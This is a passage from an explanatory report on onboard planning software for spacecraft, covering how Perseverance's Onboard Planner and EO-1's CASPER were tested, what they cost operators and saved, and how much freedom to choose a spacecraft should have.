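- August 2023: The team held a final rehearsal with the rover on Earth.
- 5 October 2023: Regular use began.

For each group of related requirements, engineers wrote a set of tests called a verification activity. They tried the tests in a quick simulation of the planner, then ran them on a workstation with the rest of the flight software. Some tests needed a real flight computer. Reviewers had to approve the results before a test counted as evidence that the planner met a requirement.

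The 2024 paper and the February 2025 talk give different totals:

| | Parjan and Gaines, first release | Reich and Chien |
|---|---|---|
| Verification activities | 32 | 35 |
| Test cases | Not given | 182 |
| Requirements met | 154 | 139, including software guidance items |
| Problems found in testing | 57 anomalies | 59 problem reports |
| Anomalies found in flight | Not given | 6 |

The talk also covers the second release, which may explain the additional activities. But it reports fewer requirements and counts them differently, so the two columns are not successive totals from one list.

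Engineers handled some problems with a workaround, such as a new flight rule for operators to follow, instead of fixing the software. This closes the problem report but adds something to check in each plan. Several of the most serious problems concerned heating, which the planner has to coordinate with other software while the rover wakes and sleeps.

### Testing EO-1's planner

EO-1's engineers faced many more possible cases because CASPER built its own detailed plans. Cichy and colleagues counted 36 conditions that could vary, such as whether a camera cover was open and how long a ground contact lasted. With only two values for each, there were 2³⁶ cases, or more than 68 billion. JPL's 2005 report gives 2³⁸, about 275 billion, because it also includes when a target comes into view and how long it stays there. At two hours per test, one computer would need almost 16 million years to run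 even the smaller number.

The engineers instead began with a typical week and varied it in three sets of tests:

- The baseline tests used the expected conditions and sequence of events.
- The varied-parameter tests drew values at random around the expected ones. For example, a ground contact normally lasted between 9 and 11 minutes, but a test might use 7 or 13. Some sets favored extreme values.
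- The environmental tests also changed conditions while a plan was running, and could introduce an unexpected event at any moment.

JPL also planned to test pairs of conditions. With 38 conditions and five values for each, there are 17,575 pairs of values. One test sets all 38 conditions, so it covers 703 pairs at once, and JPL expected to need fewer than 100 tests. These tests efficiently find conflicts between two conditions, but they can miss a conflict among three, such as the one in the earlier battery example, where any two activities were safe but all three together broke the limit.

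In the first six months, the automated tests covered more than six years of simulated operations. A new version had to run without a known failure for a simulated year on ordinary workstations, a month on slower single-board computers and a week on the flight testbeds before the team could send it to the satellite.

The engineers also wrote a safety monitor without using the models in CASPER or the executive, so it could catch an error that those two programs shared. It checked the commands they issued only for violations of safety and operating rules. Copilot and SSim offer less protection against shared errors because they have algorithms or code in common with the planner on the rover.

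Tests could miss problems when the testbeds lacked the relevant equipment. EO-1's testbeds had no real cameras, and in flight the cameras received commands several seconds later than expected. An image took only about eight seconds, so engineers changed the software to send the commands earlier. The lack of a transmitter in testing similarly led to the blocked downlink in July 2004. A testbed could also cause a false alarm. In ground tests of one type of downlink, the main computer kept restarting, but engineers traced the fault to the testbed, and the downlink worked in flight.

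### Why Perseverance needed different tests

Reich and Chien argue that tests based mainly on scenarios, like EO-1's, would not have been enough for Perseverance. The rover is more complex than the satellite, its surroundings vary more and its activities are less predictable. JPL therefore concentrated on testing individual functions, such as heating, dependencies and the handover between plans. An engineer could force a rare failure, as in the dependency test, instead of waiting for it to appear in a simulated week.

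Scenarios came second. Engineers made most of them by converting plans that Perseverance had already carried out, from sols 100 to 600, into plans for the new software. Because they had so much flight data, they dropped a formal program of randomized tests, although Reich and Chien say such a program would have been critical if the planner had been in use at landing.

Real plans are a good guide to ordinary sols, and they include delays and temperatures an engineer might not think to simulate. But people wrote those plans for a master sequence, which had little ability to reorder activities. Randomized tests might have found unusual combinations that neither the old plans nor the tests of individual functions covered.

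By 29 January 2025, the planner had carried out 257 plans covering 429 sols and revised its schedule an average of about 16 times per sol. The six anomalies found in flight come to roughly one every 70 sols, and none forced the mission to return to master sequences. The mission did not use switch groups, so this record provides no evidence about how they would perform on Mars.

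## What the options cost operators, and why Perseverance left switch groups off

Testing the Onboard Planner took about two years, but engineers did not have to repeat most of that work once the planner was in regular use. Other work has to be repeated for every plan. If operators want to offer the rover three versions of a mosaic, someone has to prepare and check all three for each new place. The people planning the next day then have to find out which version the rover took.

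The main costs are:

| Work | One-time cost | Cost in each planning shift |
|---|---|---|
| Building the software | Writing the planner and the ground tools | Little, apart from fixing bugs |
| Preparing options | Designing a way for operators to enter them | Writing commands, start windows and dependencies |
| Checking options | Validating the feature | Checking each plan that uses it |
| Training staff | Courses and rehearsals | Helping people with unfamiliar cases |
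| Interpreting the results | Building tools that reconstruct the schedule | Finding out what the spacecraft did |

JPL's talks on Perseverance give hours, dates and staff numbers for some of this work, but no price for an individual option.

### Building the system

Simple Planner is JPL's name for the Onboard Planner, the ground tools that support it and the procedures for using them. Development began in 2016, seven years before regular use. Hazelrig and colleagues report that standing meetings on the software for preparing commands took about ten hours a week from 2019, and that most of them became fortnightly in 2024. Ten hours a week is about 500 hours a year, without multiplying by the number of people attending. The ten hours cover all the command software, not only Simple Planner, but leave out a separate working group on Simple Planner.

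The team built the ground software with Simple Planner in mind, which saved work later. The mission's teams have about 50 formal agreements on the files and data they give each other. After landing, Simple Planner required them to change one agreement and add two, both about heating. But this early focus also led the team to drop or postpone improvements based on Curiosity's practices, usually for years.

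The mission also wanted to avoid running two systems side by side. Waldram explains that if Simple Planner could not handle every kind of sol, operators would have to learn Simple Planner, master sequences, and the procedures for switching between them. Planning would take longer, and command errors would be more likely. A working group therefore listed everything operators could do with a master sequence but not yet with Simple Planner. For each gap, it looked for a solution that would not be too hard for operators to use or for developers to finish.

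### Training and rehearsals

The mission began preparing its staff months before the planner went into regular use in October 2023. From February to May, the Simple Planner team met the instrument teams every week. From April to September, it ran seven planning exercises with the ground tools, including one on switching to and from master sequences.

In July, the team taught a course called Flight School to more than 150 staff, with seven sessions and more than ten hours of material. Full attendance would have taken more than 1,500 hours of staff time, though some people may have attended only part of it. The team recorded the sessions, so it could reuse them to train new staff.

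The final rehearsal ran from 2 to 14 August. Perseverance was still working on Mars, so staff had to make the test plans on what Waldram calls "off days". Mars missions at JPL had rarely, if ever, attempted a full rehearsal while operating a rover.

For about the first six months of regular use, the mission also had a specialist in the room, called the Onboard Planner Chair. This person explained how the planner was likely to behave, helped check the new command files, and prepared a record of what the rover had done. The mission meant the role to be temporary, and when it ended, other engineers took over the parts of the work that were permanent.

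Training took longer when a feature required people to change how they worked. Hazelrig and colleagues say that a seminar was enough for simple concepts, while complex ones also needed new tools to reduce the workload. Connell and colleagues found that agreeing on the new process and earning operators' trust were often harder than developing the software. They note that the flight software supports more complex constraints than the ground tools offer operators. They warn that more features do not always make software better, because operators also have to cope with the mental load.

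### Finding out what the rover did

Under a master sequence, the plan was usually a good enough record of what the rover did that sol. With the Onboard Planner, the activities and their times can differ greatly from the ground schedule. Connell and colleagues describe new software that reads the rover's data, reconstructs each schedule and compares it with the plan the team sent. A dashboard shows how the schedule changed during the sol, down to individual activities.

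These tools were mostly a one-time effort, but people still have to interpret the results before making the next plan. A switch group would add to this work. If the rover could take either a 1x4 or a 4x4 mosaic, the next team would need to know whether to expect 4 frames or 16, and whether the scientists still needed pictures of the same area.

Investigating problems takes time too. By March 2025, Simple Planner accounted for 25 of the 159 anomaly reports the mission had filed since October 2023. Waldram cautions that this count includes anything new compared with traditional operations. Only six reports concerned failed activities, and engineers caught far more problems on the ground than in flight. Heating data caused several of the failures, and people still had to review those data by hand because the new scripts were imperfect.

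### The length of a planning shift

Small daily delays can add up over a mission. If a feature added ten minutes to every planning shift and held up 20 people (both figures are invented), it would have taken about 860 hours of staff time over Perseverance's first 257 plans with the planner. That is more than half the time that 150 people would have spent on the ten-hour course.

Perseverance's 2018 mission plan called for a five-hour shift from landing onward, although its tools and processes were largely new. Hazelrig and colleagues explain that Curiosity and the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity began work on Mars with two teams for each plan, each working eight hours. By 2020, Curiosity needed one team for seven hours.

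Waldram reports that planning with Simple Planner took an average of 6.5 hours as of early 2025, 30 percent over the target. Hazelrig and colleagues report an average of less than 6 hours for single-sol plans, and say that planning has become an hour shorter since the planner was introduced. The two averages are compatible if multi-sol plans took more than 6.5 hours on average.

These figures describe the whole system, so they do not show how much time alternative activities add or save. Operators were also gaining experience and getting better tools. Optional activities may even save time in some shifts, because planners can leave them out of the ground energy check.

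Before introducing the planner, the mission team agreed on how much extra time it would tolerate. A ten-hour shift would be acceptable on the first day if the problems looked temporary. After that, a shift would count as long if it reached 8 to 8.5 hours for a single-sol plan, or 9 hours for a plan covering several sols. After several long single-sol shifts in a row, the team would review whether to keep using the planner.

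The team also estimated the burden of workarounds by multiplying each one's complexity by its duration, then adding up the results for each role and for the whole shift. Counting by role matters because several small tasks can overload one person even when the rest of the team has time to spare.

### The decision on switch groups

In 2022, JPL engineers still expected to introduce switch groups in a later release. At some point, mission engineers ranked 16 of the planner's features by usefulness. Hazelrig and colleagues define this as a combination of energy and time saved, on the ground or on the rover, and the total science return over time. Waldram's talk eight days later lists features that the mission had not switched on and would not. Several features appear in both talks or in descriptions of the planner's regular use:

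| Feature | Usefulness rank | Status in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic wake-ups and shutdowns | 1 | In use |
| Automatic heating | 2 | In use |
| Changes to the order of activities | 6 | In use |
| Optional activities | 7 | In use |
| Preferred start times | 8 | Not used |
| Switch groups | 11 | Not used |
| Expanding activities | 12 | Not used |

The ranking alone does not explain the decision, because its definition of usefulness leaves out the effort of validating a feature. Preferred start times ranked just below optional activities, but the mission dropped them too.

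According to Waldram, all the dropped features were left out because their usefulness to operations did not outweigh the work of validating them, developing operating procedures, and testing how each would work across several teams. More specific reasons varied by feature, and Waldram does not give the one for switch groups, so there is no basis for blaming a particular technical problem, such as the guards or the risk of losing mandatory activities.

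The expected-value test for a single alternative also applies to a feature, but the feature's gains must make up for the one-time effort of validating it and training staff. In the earlier example, an alternative gained 1 unit per plan after subtracting preparation. If the one-time effort were 500 units, an invented figure, the mission would need 500 plans to break even. At the rate of the planner's first 16 months, that would take more than two and a half years. A mission that waits to introduce a feature has fewer plans left in which to make up for that effort.

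Optional activities may also have reduced the benefit of switch groups. Suppose scientists need a 1x4 mosaic and would like a 2x4. Operators could make one 1x4 mosaic mandatory and add a second as an optional activity. The rover would then take the extra frames only if resources allowed, without having to choose between versions. This would be an imperfect substitute because the second half might come later, in different light, and each half might need its own setup time. JPL does not say whether this affected its decision.

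The planner's general feature for expanding activities is off, but the mission found a similar workaround, at least for drives. Waldram explains that operators can let a drive continue until a set time, while the drive's own commands stop it earlier if the battery gets too low. The rover can therefore drive farther on sols when the battery has enough charge.

JPL also rejected a smaller improvement. The scheduler cannot reschedule an activity that is about to start, and this protected period must be at least as long as a scheduling run may take. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien 2025) describes a model that predicted how long each run would take, so that the planner could shorten the period when the predicted time was short. JPL decided that the gain did not justify the added complexity and testing, and kept a fixed period.

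Chien's talk, which covers operations up to 25 September 2025, does not mention switch groups. Neither does the abstract of Chien's later talk of the same title, *Trusted AI on Mars* (2026), which covers operations up to December 2025. General talks could easily leave out a minor feature, but Waldram had already ruled out using switch groups in the future. Hazelrig and colleagues report that development and validation of the planner's flight software had also ended by March 2025, so using switch groups now would probably mean restarting some of that work.

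### What EO-1's operators saved

Planning software helped cut the cost of operating EO-1. Sherwood and colleagues cite the mission manager's estimate that the ground team's annual labor costs fell from $2.5 million to $1.0 million. The saving came from the new onboard software and ground automation together.

Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, in *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy*, give a later and more detailed estimate:

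| Work | Annual cost before | Annual cost after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission planning and writing command sequences | $800,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Planning observations | $1,140,000 | $720,000 | $420,000 |
| Total | $1,940,000 | $920,000 | $1,020,000 |

The operations team compared the cost of running EO-1 with and without the new software, assuming in both cases about 100 observations a week and the ability to switch to an urgent target within 24 hours. On that basis, planning cost about $370 per observation without the software and $180 with it. The team based the earlier cost on actual spending where it could. The mission kept to the lower budget from October 2005 to February 2006.

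Chien gave a third estimate in the Space.com article *Autonomous Software Improves Data Flow*, saying that mission costs had fallen from $3.6 million to $1.6 million a year. The three estimates probably cover different parts of the budget, but the reduction is between 53 and 60 percent in each.

It is harder to say how much of this came from letting the satellite choose. In the later paper, Sherwood and colleagues compare 16 steps of the work before and after the change. People still did the first five, including ranking the targets. ASPEN, the ground version of CASPER, took over choosing observations from the ranked list and scheduling downlinks, maneuvers and reaction-wheel commands. Software on the satellite then made the detailed plan, carried it out and replaced observations when necessary.

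The $420,000 saved on planning observations came from automating part of the selection process, so much of it was probably due to ASPEN. Automatic uploads also saved some money, because operators no longer had to send command files at weekends and the mission could reduce its staffing then.

NASA was already trying to cut EO-1's operating costs before CASPER flew. According to DeHart and Sahin (2008), in *Strategies and Techniques for Automation as Implemented in EO-1 Flight Operations*, one aim of the extended mission approved in December 2001 was to lower those costs, mainly through more automation. By 2008, the flight operations team had three people. Some of the savings might therefore have come without an onboard planner.

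### The $115.5 million estimate

The report that gives the $2.5 million and $1.0 million figures also estimates a total benefit of $115.5 million over five years. Only $7.5 million of this comes from lower operating costs, at $1.5 million a year. The other $108 million comes from the assumed tenfold increase in the value of EO-1's science.

Sherwood and colleagues get their starting value of $2.4 million a year from eight paid images a day at $1,000 each, for 25 days a month. If k is the number of times by which the value increases, the five-year benefit in millions of dollars is:

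$$B = 5\,[\,2.4(k-1) + 1.5\,]$$

The result depends almost entirely on k:

| Increase in science value | Five-year benefit |
|---|---|
| None (k = 1) | $7.5 million |
| Half as much again (k = 1.5) | $13.5 million |
| Twice as much (k = 2) | $19.5 million |
| Ten times as much (k = 10) | $115.5 million |

Sherwood and colleagues call a tenfold increase conservative compared with the 100-fold gain per megabyte. But that gain came from sending less data, so it does not support any particular value for k. Even if the software had doubled the value of the science, the benefit would have been about a sixth of the published total.

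The price of an image is also a poor measure of its scientific value. SpaceNews reported that the mission set its prices to recover running costs of about $5 million a year. If prices follow costs, cheaper operations should lead to cheaper images, and the calculation would then give the same science a lower value.

The estimate is not a net benefit, because it does not subtract the cost of developing, testing and uploading the software. But it covers only five years, and EO-1 used the software for about 12 years after making it the primary planning system. At the later estimate of $1.02 million a year, the labor savings over those 12 years would have been about $12 million. That is a more plausible case for the software than $115.5 million, although the mission's costs could have changed over that time.

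### Why observation requests may cost less

A reusable observation request may take operators less work than a new set of alternatives for a rover. This is an inference from how the two systems work, not a measurement.

EO-1's engineers had to build a model of the satellite once, and CASPER could then use it to plan each observation. Images of a volcano and a lake needed different targets and settings, but many of the same steps. If the model had taken 5,000 hours to build (an invented figure), that would be about one hour for each of the 5,200 observations in the first year, or about 12 minutes per observation after five years at the same rate.

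EO-1 also returned to the same places, so scientists could request the same scene again. A rover usually moves on, and at each new site the team has to choose rocks, work out whether the arm can reach them, and point the cameras. Offering several versions of an activity adds to this work, much of which may be useless after the next drive.

People still had to rank and test the requests they reused. The team could upload a week of requests at once, but it expected to send corrections to their times and pointing every day. Errors in the satellite model could cause a mission even more trouble, because one mistake could affect many observations.

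Some of Perseverance's work is more like EO-1's requests. Waldram reports that optional activities have been particularly useful for observing the atmosphere, usually at the same time each day. Pictures of the sky don't depend on which rocks are nearby, so the team can probably reuse more of its preparation than it could for a mosaic of a new outcrop.

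## How much a spacecraft can still adapt

A planner limited to approved options will sometimes miss opportunities that a freer planner would take. To measure this loss, a team can replay the same events with a fixed plan, the restricted planner and a planner with wider choice. All three should start with the same battery charge and face the same temperatures, faults and activity durations. The team then measures how much mandatory work each one completes, how much extra science it adds and what resources it leaves unused.

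Suppose a team replays 100 sols and gets these invented results:

| | Fixed plan | Restricted planner | Wider choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory activities completed, out of 500 | 485 | 494 | 490 |
| Extra observations | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| Energy discarded | 10% | 5% | 3% |

The share of the extra science that the restricted planner keeps is:

$$\text{Share kept} = \frac{E_{\text{restricted}} - E_{\text{fixed}}}{E_{\text{wider}} - E_{\text{fixed}}}$$

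Here E is the number of extra observations, so the share is 60/80, or 75 percent. The restricted planner also completes four more mandatory activities than the freer one. The team should report that difference separately, because in a single score a few extra pictures could offset a missed drive.

Discarded energy shows whether the rover ran out of approved work. If the battery is full and the rover has nothing to do, another approved option might have helped. Energy left in the battery isn't wasted, because the rover can use it the next sol.

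The freer planner should have only the information the spacecraft would have at the time, unlike the comparison scheduler in the switch-group simulations. A replay also becomes less reliable after the first sol, because a rover that drives farther starts the next sol in a different place.

### Expected and unexpected events

The replay should separate known uncertainty from events nobody listed. Operators don't know when a drive will end, but they can prepare for it to end early. Reich and Chien describe Flexible Execution, a small program on Perseverance that runs once a second and can start the next activity early or delay it without building a new schedule. The full scheduler runs when something larger changes, such as when an activity fails.

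The rover can also handle some unforeseen problems, as long as the planner tracks their effects. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Sol 1250, near the coldest time of the year. The heaters for the arm's wrist took nearly 30 minutes longer than either the ground models or past experience suggested. Under a master sequence, the first arm movement would have failed, as had happened eight times between sols 142 and 777 when heating ran late. The planner had no information about the cause of the delay, but it waited until the arm was warm, and the plan had enough slack for the arm work and a later drive. Verma and colleagues estimate that this avoided two planning cycles of recovery work.

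In late 2024, the rover reached a 75-meter stretch of ground so featureless that its cameras could not track its movement (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *Roving on the Edge*). Drives stopped early on sols 1339 and 1342. The engineers then turned off the usual response to tracking failures and wrote a check that required tracking to work only once every 20 meters. They chose that distance because the rover can still free itself after turning its wheels for 20 meters without moving forward. On sol 1347, the rover crossed the last 26 meters of featureless ground and its tracking recovered.

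A longer list of alternatives would have helped on those two sols only if someone had already thought of this check. If the rover had been freer to choose among existing activities, it might have done something else useful, but it still would not have completed the drive.

### What Perseverance gained from its first release

The mission introduced the planner's abilities in stages. The first release kept activities in their original order but let them start earlier or later and take more or less time than predicted. It mainly saved energy, because the rover could go back to sleep sooner and run its heaters for less time.

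Verma and colleagues estimate that in the first year these savings came to about 10 percent of the output of the rover's generator, which makes electricity from the heat of radioactive decay. Much of that output goes to unavoidable loads, such as the rover's core electronics and survival heating. The savings were more than 20 percent of the energy left for everything else.

The rover could not use all the energy it saved. Parjan and Gaines reported that in the planner's first months, the rover discarded 20 percent of it because the battery had reached its charge limit. Verma and colleagues put the loss at about half of the saved energy over the first year. The planner disposed of the surplus by keeping the computer awake. The energy lost this way was more than twice what the rover used for all its driving in the same period.

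Most of this loss came from cautious planning on the ground, which gave the rover too little approved work to use the energy it had. Operators planned for the battery to fall to its lowest permitted level, but the ground model overestimated how much energy the work would take. Over the year, the battery's actual low point was more than 12 percentage points above the limit, enough for almost two more hours of driving. Of 45 weekend plans lasting three sols, 35 ended with the battery above 90 percent and one ended below 80.

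The savings were most useful after a failure. On sols 942 and 947, fault protection for position sensors interrupted attempts to collect a rock sample. The planner canceled the heating and computer time for the rest of the sampling and for anything that depended on it. This saved about 1,000 watt-hours in each plan, nearly 40 percent of the battery's capacity. In the next weekend plan, starting on sol 949, the rover finished collecting the sample and drove more than 300 meters. Verma and colleagues think that with a master sequence, the rover would have needed a sol to recharge and then three more weekday planning cycles to reach the same point.

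The planner also made drives longer. One drive, to the place where Perseverance would wait while the Sun blocked communication with Earth, went 70 meters farther than predicted. Parjan and Gaines report that this freed a whole sol for other work. According to Verma and colleagues, starting earlier and stopping later added tens of meters to an average autonomous drive. The added distance totaled nearly 800 meters from October 2023 to September 2024. Perseverance drove less than 10 kilometers in that time, so the planner accounted for about 8 percent or more of the distance.

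That year was a poor test of longer drives because, for part of it, difficult terrain kept the rover from driving on its own. In a weekend plan that began on Sol 1003, operators tried to drive nearly 800 meters over two sols, but a fault stopped the drive before its autonomous part began.

### Optional activities in use

The second release allowed the planner to change the order of activities, extend drives and add optional activities. Optional activities let the rover use saved energy on the same sol, before the battery fills and the rover has to discard the energy.

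Chien gives the only overall figures for optional activities, from an informal analysis of more than 300 sols beginning with Sol 1319. The rover carried out 96 percent of its optional activities, which added about 7.7 percent to the activities operators had planned directly. The 7.7 percent figure appears to be based on the number of activities, so a short picture of the sky would count as much as a long measurement with the arm.

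The 96 percent figure shows that optional activities worked, but also that the planner rarely had to turn one down, so the rover faced few hard choices. Much of the benefit probably came from letting operators offer work that the ground model would have ruled out. Because the planner refused so little, they could probably have offered more.

A change in timing can also improve an observation. The dust-devil movie that ran two hours early was an optional activity, and Waldram quotes a scientist who was pleased with the result. This is only one case, and a planner could also move an observation to a worse time. Operators can prevent that by narrowing the start window, though this gives the planner less flexibility.

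The effect on SHERLOC, an instrument on the rover's arm that looks for organic compounds, is less clear. Chien explains that it works best within a certain temperature range. Master sequences often overheated it because operators had to allow for the coldest likely conditions. With the planner, heating can start later and the observation can begin as soon as the instrument is ready. Waldram, however, lists SHERLOC among the rover parts unsuited to flexible heating, because its lowest and highest permitted temperatures are close together. Both could be right if small adjustments to the heating help the instrument and large ones put it at risk.

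Chien argues that the largest benefit is finishing a chain of scientific work in fewer sols, since the rover spends fewer of them recharging. He also notes that the planner was controlling Perseverance when it collected a sample from the rock Cheyava Falls on Sol 1215. NASA later announced that the sample contained a potential sign of ancient life. The planner evidently did not hinder this work, but the rover might have collected the same sample with a master sequence.

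### The flight record and the missing comparison

The planner now has a long record on Mars. Waldram gives the totals to January 2025, and Chien's 2025 talk and 2026 abstract give later ones:

| | 29 January 2025 | 25 September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 257 | 384 | Over 400 |
| Sols covered | 429 | 656 | Over 700 |
| Scheduling cycles | 6,917 | 10,688 | Not given |
| Activities carried out | 7,810 | 11,864 | Over 12,000 |
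| Distance driven | 13 km | 17.4 km | Over 20 km |
| Images | Over 70,000 | Over 105,000 | Over 100,000 |
| Rock cores | 4 | 8 | More than 10 |

A scheduling cycle is one run of the scheduler, and Reich and Chien report 5 to 55 cycles per sol.

These totals show that the mission could rely on the planner, but not how much the planner added, because a rover with a master sequence would also have driven, taken pictures and collected cores. Perseverance cannot repeat a sol with a different planner, and the effects of one sol carry over into the next. Verma and colleagues say it is nearly impossible to work out accurately what the rover would have done under the old method.

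The closest thing to a controlled comparison was a simulation that engineers ran before the planner went into use. They simulated plans from a fast driving campaign on sols 385 to 410 with the planner in control, to see how the drive distances would differ. Parjan and Gaines describe this work but do not give the distances.

Later driving records are even harder to interpret. On 19 June 2025, Perseverance drove 411.7 meters, the longest drive by any rover in one sol. Maimone and colleagues credit the operations team, which started the drive as soon as the motors were warm and extended it late into the day by keeping the Sun out of the cameras' view. The planner helps with early starts, but it is unclear how many of those meters it added. The mission also installed new driving software in August 2025, so simply comparing distances before and after the planner's introduction would mix the effects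 of the two changes.

The mission could still run the three-way replay for single sols, because it has recorded temperatures, durations and faults, and has a simulator that includes the flight software. But it would have to build the planner that chooses from a wider range of options.

### Approving a rule instead of a list

People can leave more to a spacecraft by approving a rule for choosing targets, as they do with AEGIS. The targets then don't have to be fixed in advance, although the spacecraft always responds by pointing an instrument and taking a measurement. AEGIS still depends on people's expectations, since a strange rock that doesn't match the scientists' description may score poorly even if a geologist would have stopped to look at it.

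The natural baseline for judging AEGIS is blind shots taken with the same instrument after the same drives, but the four from Curiosity's first campaign are too few to be reliable.

Engineers also set limits on slopes and obstacles for Perseverance's autonomous driving, and the rover finds its own route within them. By December 2025, it had driven about 75 percent of its total distance this way, according to Maimone and colleagues.

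The original rule allowed slopes of up to 16 degrees, a limit based on tests of a Curiosity model in pure sand. It suited nearly all the ground that Perseverance crossed in its first three years. But from March to May 2024, the rover met steeper and rockier terrain, where the software could not find a permitted route. People had to plan each drive themselves, and only as far as they could see. Verma and colleagues report that these drives averaged 43 meters per sol, compared with 130 for autonomous drives. Engineers later adjusted the limits, the commands and the software.

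A bad item on a list usually spoils one activity, whereas a rule that doesn't suit the terrain can slow a mission for two months. But people can also correct the rule for all later drives with a single fix.

### Dynamic targeting

Dynamic targeting applies a rule in about a minute. A satellite looks at the ground ahead, analyzes the picture and decides where to point before it passes over. Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6*, tested this on a small satellite launched in March 2024, using a rule for avoiding clouds:

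1. The satellite tilts forward by 40 to 50 degrees and takes a picture. At an altitude of 500 kilometers, this gives it between 60 and 90 seconds before it passes over the same area.
2. While it turns back toward the ground below, a neural network marks the clouds in the picture.
3. The software adds up the cloud in each part of the picture from left to right and finds the clearest section that would fit in an image.
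4. It looks up the angle for that section in a table that people have calculated on the ground.
5. The satellite rolls to that angle and takes the final image.

People approve the rule and the permitted angles, but not the exact piece of ground in the image. They also have to foresee some geometric complications, such as the Earth's rotation, which can move the ground sideways by almost 42 kilometers in 90 seconds. The team built a correction for this into the angles.

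In early tests, the colors in the forward-looking pictures did not line up, which interfered with cloud detection. As with the featureless ground on Mars, the software could not handle this problem on its own, so the team switched to a version that used a single band of light.

CogniSAT-6 made its test flights between July and September 2025, eight of them by 29 August. The flights showed that the satellite could complete the whole cycle in a single pass. It can avoid taking cloudy images, whereas EO-1 discarded them after taking them.

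Chien and colleagues do not report how many more clear images this produced. The satellite's forward-looking pictures could help estimate the gain, because each one also shows the view it would have had pointing straight down. If that view were 60 percent cloud and the chosen one 20 percent, the rule would have gained 40 percentage points of clear ground on that pass. Averaging the difference over every pass, including those where the rule chose badly, would give a fair comparison with fixed pointing.

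The same approach could help with events that move or grow. JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025) describes a proposed satellite that would find storm clouds and keep its radar pointed at them for six to eight minutes as it flew over. In another proposal, a leading satellite would spot an event and tell a following one where to look. JPL planned a one-year demonstration with several satellites for 2026 and 2027.

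### A lander that cannot wait for Earth

A spacecraft may need a wider choice of actions if it can rarely get help from the ground. *Analyzing the Efficacy of Flexible Execution, Replanning, and Plan Optimization* (Wang, Russino and colleagues, 2022) studies a proposed lander for Europa, an icy moon of Jupiter. The lander would dig a trench, collect and analyze samples, and send the results to Earth. Its battery could not be recharged, and it would be out of contact for more than 42 of every 84 hours.

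The study compared four ways of responding when a task fails:

- **Static:** The lander abandons the rest of its plan.
- **Ground:** It waits for people to solve the problem.
- **Flexible execution:** It can delay a task until conditions are right, or try a failed task again. If that doesn't work, it waits for Earth.
- **Replanning:** It tries flexible execution first, then makes a new plan, and waits for Earth only if both fail. It can also change its plan when a site turns out to be more valuable than expected.

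Wang and colleagues assumed that 10 percent of tasks would fail. Flexible execution could fix 30 percent of those failures, and replanning could fix 60 percent of the rest. In a plan of 100 tasks, the lander would therefore wait for Earth 10 times under the ground strategy, 7 times with flexible execution and 2.8 times with replanning. They estimated the value of the replanning strategy as:

$$U = d\,u_d + u\,[\,b - n(P_g c_g + P_r c_r)\,]$$

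In this formula, b is the energy budget, u is the average value gained per unit of energy, and n is the number of tasks. P_g is the chance that a task fails in a way only Earth can fix, and c_g is the energy used while waiting. P_r is the chance of a failure that replanning can fix, and c_r is the energy such a failure uses. The first term adds the value of discoveries, with d opportunities worth u_d each.

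Suppose the lander has enough energy for 100 equal tasks, a wait for Earth uses as much energy as three tasks, and replanning uses as much as half a task. These energy figures are invented. The static strategy would complete about 10 tasks before stopping. The ground strategy would have energy left for 70 tasks, flexible execution for 79, and replanning for 89.5. Two discoveries, each worth five ordinary tasks, would raise the value of replanning to 99.5 tasks.

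Wang and colleagues then simulated each strategy 50 times in each of three scenarios. In the basic scenario, energy use varied around the predicted amount. In the other two, tasks used on average 10 percent more or 10 percent less energy than predicted. The strategies generally ranked in the order the formulas predicted, with replanning best.

Nearly all the value came from data that reached Earth, so a 10 percent change in energy did not change the result by 10 percent. A little extra energy could let the lander complete one more sample, or it might add nothing useful. When tasks used more energy than predicted, replanning lost some of its advantage, but the lander could switch to work that needed less energy, such as taking a panorama. The ground strategy's result hardly changed in that case. When tasks used less energy than predicted, the ground strategy did considerably better because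 the lander could finish another sample.

Much of this ranking follows from the study's assumptions. Wang and colleagues chose the share of failures that each method could fix, and they assumed that waiting for Earth always worked. They also let replanning take advantage of discoveries, so the results do not show how much of its lead came from recovering after failures and how much from choosing better tasks. The static strategy was an especially weak baseline because it stopped at the first failure, even if the remaining tasks did not depend on the failed one.

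Even when it replanned, the lander could not create new kinds of tasks. Its options were two digging sites, four sampling targets, raw or compressed data, and some observations that used fewer resources. The study therefore supports giving a remote spacecraft more freedom to combine prepared tasks, but it provides little evidence about actions nobody has prepared.

### Brief events, rare contact and the next plan

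The case for onboard choice is strongest for brief events. CogniSAT-6 has only 60 to 90 seconds between seeing a cloud and flying over it, so it cannot wait for someone on Earth to choose an angle. EO-1's second image of Erebus, taken hours after the first, is a slower example. These flights show that software can respond in time, but they do not measure the total scientific gain.

When contact with Earth is rare, the argument for letting a spacecraft adapt depends on how much it loses by waiting. Chien, de la Croix and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Scheduling and Execution to Address Uncertainty for a Planetary Lander*, expect the Europa lander to last about 30 days. A single 42-hour wait would take nearly 6 percent of that time, as well as energy the lander could not replace. Wagner, Mauceri and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstrating Autonomy for Complex Space Missions*, conclude that such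 a mission would be too far away to rely on human control. This evidence comes from mission design and simulation, since no lander has gone to Europa.

Perseverance's operators reply that predictable outcomes protect the next plan. They therefore refuse branching outcomes and, as Parjan and Gaines explain, use dependencies to keep the rover from straying far from the original plan, though a drive that goes 70 meters farther than expected still counts as the planned drive.

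Suppose a restricted planner delivers 10 units of science every sol. A freer one delivers 12, but its unexpected choices leave the team without a usable plan on one sol in five. Over ten sols, the restricted planner delivers 100 units and the freer one 96. With these figures, the freer planner delivers more only if the team loses fewer than one sol in six.

Nobody has measured how much a Mars rover would lose if a freer onboard planner left the ground team unsure of its state. The best evidence for the operators' view comes from Curiosity's restricted sols, when the team had to plan without knowing the rover's current state. Those sols show how much a rover loses this way, but the cause was the timing of relay passes rather than the rover's own choices.

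The operators' argument also applies less well to a satellite like CogniSAT-6. It stays in the same orbit whichever patch of ground it photographs, so the next plan needs little change. A lander on Europa would have fewer planning cycles to protect, but a bad choice of digging site could use up energy it could not replace.

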